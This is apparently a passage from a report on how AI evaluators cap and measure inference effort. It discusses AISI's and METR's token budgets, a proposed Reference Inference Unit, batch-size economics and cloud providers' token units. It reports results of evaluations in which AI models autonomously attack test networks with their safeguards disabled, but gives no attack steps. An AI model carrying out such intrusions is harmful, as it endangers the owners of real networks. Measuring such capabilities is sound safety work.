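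GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports, AISI acknowledged that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. But the security company Irregular also found a large gap between Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in its own cyber tests. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones on one benchmark, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Differences in tokenizer or budget are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

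Zero Energy is a limited measure of real attacks because AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

### Why evaluators use token caps

Despite these problems, a token cap is a reasonable choice. It is simple to state, and an evaluator can enforce it from the provider's usage records without knowing anything about the model's internals. To set an equal limit on computation, the evaluator would need to know the number of active parameters, which most closed labs don't publish. An equal time limit would favour models on faster or less busy servers.

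A spending limit has a different drawback. At AISI's estimated prices, $85 would buy about 7 billion DeepSeek-V4-Pro tokens, and that number would change whenever a provider changed its prices. A spending limit is still better for estimating what an attacker with a given amount of money could do.

Caps also keep testing affordable. Ten full runs of Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones cost about $850, and without a limit a stuck model could continue indefinitely. A low cap can keep a test from becoming too easy. METR (2026) quotes AISI as explaining that, without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons.

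Most importantly, raising the token cap in stages produces a curve for each model that shows how much it gains from a larger budget, as long as the harness and settings stay fixed. For safety, this may matter more than whether two models used the same amount of computation. A model that can break into a network for $168 is a risk regardless of how much computation its predecessor used.

METR points out that such curves are harder to interpret because a model's progress 10 million tokens into a 100-million-token run may differ from what it would achieve if told it had only 10 million. With the smaller budget, it might skip slow preparation and try for quick results. Separate runs at each budget would avoid this problem but cost more.

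### How METR sets its limits

METR's time-horizon tests give models token limits high enough for their success rate to level off. The exact limit matters less at that point because raising it would barely change the score. The current version of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the same method with a larger set of tasks. The method works only if scores do level off, but the newest models AISI tested were still improving on cyber tasks at budgets above 100 million tokens.

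METR also describes fixing the result and comparing what each model needs to reach it. AISI did this for the tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This method avoids having to decide how large the allowance should be, but it leaves out every task that only one of the models can reliably solve. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, so it has no cost to compare there.

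METR allows expenditure to be measured in money, tokens or time, but recommends including all costs, such as those of any experiments an agent runs. A token cap alone doesn't account for all of them.

### What an evaluation should record

AISI now tests models at several token budgets and is trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point at which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. Reporting results at several budgets would show whether a low score came from the model's ability or the token limit.

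To compare effort, readers would also need the tokens split into new input, cached input and output, with reasoning counted as output. For The Last Ones, they would then know exactly how much each model wrote instead of estimating it from prices. With the number of model calls and the rule for trimming the conversation, they could also see how much of the budget was used for rereading.

Evaluators should also record each run's elapsed time, its cost at stated prices, the effort setting, the harness version, and the processor or GPU hours used by programs the model started. Elapsed time can't substitute for processor or GPU hours, because a ten-hour run may consist mostly of waiting for a server.

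Finally, evaluators should record why each run ended. One of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs on Zero Energy stopped because of an infrastructure fault, and AISI rightly reported it separately. A run may end because it reaches its token limit, the model gives up or the run crashes. The score may be the same in all three cases, but only the first suggests that a larger budget could have changed the result.

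## A proposed common unit for inference work

A shared token cap would give models more nearly equal computation if evaluators could first convert every model's tokens into one unit. Aun and colleagues propose the Reference Inference Unit (RIU) so that network operators can sell AI services and settle bills with one another. One RIU is the work of generating one token with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, stored at one byte per parameter. The model runs on one GPU with 2,048 tokens of context while the GPU handles 32 requests at once. On the team's NVIDIA RTX 5000 Ada cards, one RIU took 0.242 joules.

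Every other model gets its own published rates for converting its work into RIUs. The definition has to fix the batch size (the number of requests processed simultaneously) because the hardware resources used per token depend heavily on it.

### Why batch size changes the cost of a token

To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights and the request's stored context, which is the set of intermediate results for all the text so far. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) describes how a server shares part of this work. At each step, the GPU reads the weights once and uses them for every request in the batch. It also reads each request's own stored context, then produces one new token per request. Finished requests leave the batch, and new ones can join before the next step. The data moved per token is therefore

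data per token = W/n + K

W is the size of the weights, n is the number of requests, and K is the stored context of one request. With W = 8 GB and K = 0.25 GB, which is roughly the reference setup, the formula gives:

| Requests at once (n) | Weights per token | Context per token | Data per token | Data per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 GB | 0.25 GB | 8.25 GB | 8.25 GB |
| 2 | 4 GB | 0.25 GB | 4.25 GB | 8.5 GB |
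| 8 | 1 GB | 0.25 GB | 1.25 GB | 10 GB |
| 32 | 0.25 GB | 0.25 GB | 0.5 GB | 16 GB |

With 32 requests instead of one, the GPU generates 32 times as many tokens per step but moves less than twice as much data. The RTX 5000 Ada can read at most 576 GB per second, so a step takes at least 14 milliseconds with one request and 28 milliseconds with 32. Each user waits about twice as long for a token, while the data moved per token falls by a factor of 16.5.

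The rule of two operations per active parameter doesn't capture this effect, because the arithmetic per token stays the same throughout. Memory speed usually limits generation, so the RIU measures output by the amount of data moved.

Batch size is limited because the stored contexts fill the GPU's memory. Aun and colleagues calculate that the reference model can handle 70 requests at once on their GPU, at which point a token costs 22.5 times less than with a single request. Under other assumptions about memory, precision and context length, the factor ranged from 10 to 48.

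Batched requests share fewer weight reads in mixture-of-experts models, because different requests need different blocks of weights. When the batch for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b grew from 1 request to 64, the weights read per step rose from 4.1 GB to 13.2 GB. The weights read per token still fell from 4.1 GB to about 0.2 GB.

Energy measurements show the same pattern on larger hardware. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) tested seven model configurations on a server with eight GPUs. On average, handling one request at a time took 6.6 times as much energy per token as running the server at full load. In separate tests of very long outputs, the last tokens took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first ones. Longer contexts require reading more data and leave room for fewer requests in the batch.

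### How the unit weights prompts, output and context

A GPU processes many prompt tokens in one pass, so one reading of the weights covers all of them and arithmetic becomes the limit. The RIU therefore charges for new prompt tokens by the number of operations and for output tokens by the data moved. Leaving out images and some small terms, the formula is

RIUs ≈ a × new prompt tokens + b × output tokens + m × output tokens × average context

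The weights for the reference model follow from the paper's figures. At a batch size of 32, the model weights and the stored context each make up about half the data, so b is about 0.5 and m is about 0.5 divided by 2,048, or 0.000244. The paper's comparison of cached and new prompt tokens implies that a is about 0.057.

Aun and colleagues use a typical job with 1,800 prompt tokens, 30% of them cached, and 420 output tokens. The context averages about 2,010 tokens during generation.

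| Part of the job | Calculation | RIUs |
|---|---|---|
| Processing new prompt tokens | 1,260 × 0.057 | 72 |
| Reading the weights for output | 420 × 0.5 | 210 |
| Reading the context for output | 420 × 2,010 × 0.000244 | 206 |
| Total | | 488 |

Reading the context accounts for 42% of the job's RIUs, but a plain token count omits it. If the job had 420 prompt tokens and 1,800 output tokens instead, it would still total 2,220 tokens but would take about 1,500 RIUs, three times as many.

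Reasoning tokens count the same as other output tokens because the model generates them the same way. Each one requires a forward pass that reads the model's weights and the context, whether or not the user sees the result. The billing record still lists reasoning tokens separately so that an auditor can check them.

Caching saves less work than its price suggests, because the model still has to read a cached token's stored results for every token it generates. With 420 output tokens, a cached prompt token should take 64% as much work as a new one, and the team measured 58%. Providers often charge only 5 to 10% of the normal input price for cached tokens, so the price of output covers the rest of the cost.

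### Why no meter can be exact

Ideally, a meter would charge each request for exactly the hardware it used. Aun and colleagues prove that no meter can meet all three of these conditions:

- **Additive:** the charge for a group of requests is the sum of the individual charges.
- **Independent:** a request's charge doesn't depend on which other requests the server handles at the same time.
- **Exact:** total charges are always proportional to the hardware resources used.

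The proof compares running n identical requests together with running them one at a time, where each request generates T tokens. Running them together takes T steps. Each step reads the weights (W) once and all n contexts (K each), so the GPU moves T × (W + nK) of data in total. If the requests run one at a time, they take nT steps and the GPU moves nT × (W + K), which is larger whenever n is more than one.

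With the figures from the table, 32 requests of 100 tokens each move 1,600 GB when run together and 26,400 GB when run one at a time. An exact meter must give different totals for these two cases. An independent meter assigns each request the same amount in both, so if it is also additive, its two totals are equal. A meter therefore can't be exact, independent and additive at once.

Every billing scheme therefore gives up one condition. A fixed price per token isn't exact. Dividing up the measured cost afterwards makes a customer's charge depend on who else was using the server. Renting out GPU time produces no per-request charges to add up. The RIU gives up exactness by assuming a batch size of 32, regardless of the real batch size. The operator records the real size and makes a separate adjustment to recover its costs.

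The theorem also matters for measuring effort, because a single request's hardware use depends on how one chooses to divide the shared work. *JouleShare* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a shared total. It assigns each request the energy that request adds to the batch, averaged over every order in which the requests could have joined. The paper reports energy measurements for all 255 possible combinations of requests in groups of eight.

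Compared with this standard, dividing the energy by token count assigned nearly a quarter of it to the wrong requests. The error was 5 to 8% for ordinary chats with short prompts but reached 46% in a test that mixed short and very long prompts, because long prompts add many tokens but relatively little energy. A simple formula with separate weights for prompt and output tokens cut the average error to between 6 and 9%, which supports weighting them separately in the RIU.

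### How well the unit matched hardware costs

Aun and colleagues tested several billing methods in a simulation with five customers and four models. They measured mispricing by dividing each customer's share of the bill by that customer's share of GPU time, then dividing the highest result by the lowest. A perfect method would score 1. If two customers each use 20% of the GPU time, but one pays 30% of the bill and the other pays 10%, the mispricing between them is a factor of three.

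| Billing method | Mispricing |
|---|---|
| Every token counts the same | 7.36 |
| List prices for each model | 5.05 |
| RIUs | 2.39 |
| RIUs adjusted for the real batch size | 1.06 |

Most of the error left in the plain RIU comes from its assumed batch size of 32 requests. The simulated batches averaged between 5 and 19 requests, depending on the model.

The simulation used speeds measured on the team's GPUs and records of real traffic, but the customers and bills were simulated. The researchers also chose the rule that defined the true cost, which charged each request for its own prompt and context and an equal share of the weights. The adjusted unit uses much the same model of costs, so a score near 1 partly reflects that similarity. The ranking of the methods stayed the same when the researchers divided the time differently.

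Price lists fitted to each model's own traffic are simpler and did nearly as well as the adjusted RIU, scoring between 1.07 and 1.19. When the load changed, their scores rose to between 1.48 and 1.66, while the adjusted RIU stayed below 1.1. Recording the batch size therefore helps most on servers whose load varies.

The strongest evidence is a smaller test on real hardware. The team fitted an energy formula and fixed it before applying it to eight 150-second runs. For the reference model, the adjusted estimates were within 9% of the measured energy, while estimates that assumed a batch of 32 were up to 70.5% too low. For gpt-oss-20b, the error reached 26% even with the adjustment, because the formula ignored how the model's weight traffic grows with batch size. All these tests used one type of GPU and fairly small models.

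### Google's and Microsoft's units

Cloud providers already convert tokens into common units when they sell reserved capacity. Google Cloud's *Calculate Provisioned Throughput requirements* calls the conversion weights "burndown rates". For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a new input token counts as 1, a cached one as 0.1 and an output token as 5. A request with 1,500 new input tokens and 300 output tokens counts as 3,000. Ten such requests per second need 30,000 per second, and one unit of capacity provides 675 per second for this model, so the customer must buy 45 units. According to Google Cloud's *Frequently asked questions*, a unit has a fixed price and capacity but supports fewer tokens on models that need more resources.

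Google's rates reflect context length only in large steps. Google Cloud's *Supported models* lists an output weight of 6 for Gemini 3 Pro with prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and 9 with longer prompts. Reasoning tokens have the same weight as other output tokens, as they do in the RIU.

Microsoft uses a similar formula on its Azure cloud:

normalized tokens = uncached input tokens + r × output tokens

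For GPT-5.2, r is 8, so a request with 200 input tokens and 20 output tokens counts as 200 + 8 × 20 = 360. Cached tokens count as zero. The typical job from the RIU paper would count as 3,414 on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4,620 on GPT-5.2. These totals aren't comparable, because each is measured in its own model's input tokens.

The weights also depend on prices. Microsoft generally sets r to match the ratio between a model's output and input prices, and Google's weights for Claude Opus 4.5 have the same ratios as Anthropic's prices. A discount can change such a ratio even if the hardware stays the same. In a promotion for GPT-5.6 Sol, Microsoft announced that it would cut the price per million tokens from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output, which lowers the ratio from 6 to 5. If Microsoft lowered r to match, each output token would count for less, even though generating it took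 the same work.

The capacity figures are no better a guide to how much arithmetic a model does. One Azure unit supports 2,800 input tokens per minute on DeepSeek-V4-Flash but only 200 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 14-fold difference. Judging by active parameters, Pro does less than four times as much arithmetic per token as Flash. Hardware, batch sizes or pricing could explain the rest of the difference. Aun and colleagues point out that neither company publishes how it derived its weights or how large their error may be. A customer planning capacity with one seller can tolerate this, but it means the units can't be used to compare work across companies.

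### RIUs as a measure of effort

The plain RIU is more suitable than the adjusted one for comparing effort. Answering the same question takes a model no more work at night, when the server is nearly empty, than at noon, but the adjusted figure could be many times higher. The adjusted figure is the right one for comparing cost or energy.

The plain unit would correct several faults of raw counts. It would account for model size, separate processing input from generating output, and give more weight to tokens with a long context. It would also add up all the attempts in a parallel run, if the provider reports them. It would not remove the differences between languages that tokenizers cause.

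Yang and Armour's measurements of 86 open-weight models show how much such a correction matters. Ranking two configurations by output tokens gave the wrong order for energy use in 18 to 24% of cases. Two of Google's Gemma models generated nearly the same number of tokens, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other. Energy use varied about fourfold across the four platforms that ran the same models, but the models ranked almost identically on each, so the choice of a reference GPU matters little for ranking.

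The main obstacle is that the conversion rates depend on details such as active parameters, numerical precision and the design of the attention layers. Anyone can look these up for an open-weight model, but most closed labs don't publish them. Timing tests can't replace this information. Aun and colleagues show that even an outsider who controlled the batch size could recover only some of the ratios between the rates, not their absolute level. Customers of a closed API can't control the batch size. The provider would therefore have to declare its rates, and an auditor would have to check them.

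Companies have been disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the set of companies and the criteria also changed. The index covers much more than model design. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, but their open-weight models are among the easiest to convert into RIUs.

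The RIU also leaves out external computation, since the proposal covers only requests to models. On the team's card, one RIU takes roughly a millisecond. A search program that kept the card busy for 40 seconds would therefore use about as much GPU time as 40,000 RIUs, but the meter would record none of it. By the same rough conversion, the 30 GPU-years used for RSA-896 would come to nearly a trillion RIUs. An evaluator could use this conversion to add external GPU time to the total.

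The unit also does not measure whether the computation was useful. It counts a tenth check of a correct answer at the same rate as the reasoning that found it, and it does not adjust for differences in how much models can do in a forward pass. In Yang and Armour's tests, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning used 27 times as much energy as Gemma-4-26B-A4B without it but scored slightly lower, 77.6 against 79.5. RIUs would probably show a large gap too, and a reader who assumed that more RIUs meant better results would pick the wrong model.

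Other proposals define the unit partly by model quality. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) defines a Standard Inference Token as one token from any model that reaches benchmark scores based on GPT-4 Turbo's results. That may suit a financial contract, but a token from a small model that barely qualifies counts the same as one from a model a hundred times its size.

*Token Arena* (2026) instead calculates the energy per correct answer:

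joules per correct answer = joules per token × tokens per problem / share of problems solved

Suppose one model uses 2 joules per token and 1,000 tokens per problem, and solves 80% of the problems. Another uses 0.5 joules per token and 5,000 tokens per problem, and solves 90%. The first needs 2,500 joules per correct answer and the second about 2,800, which is nearly the same despite the fivefold difference in tokens. Energy per correct answer measures only efficiency, and only on the chosen problems. If a model solves none of them, its energy per correct answer is infinite, however long it ran.
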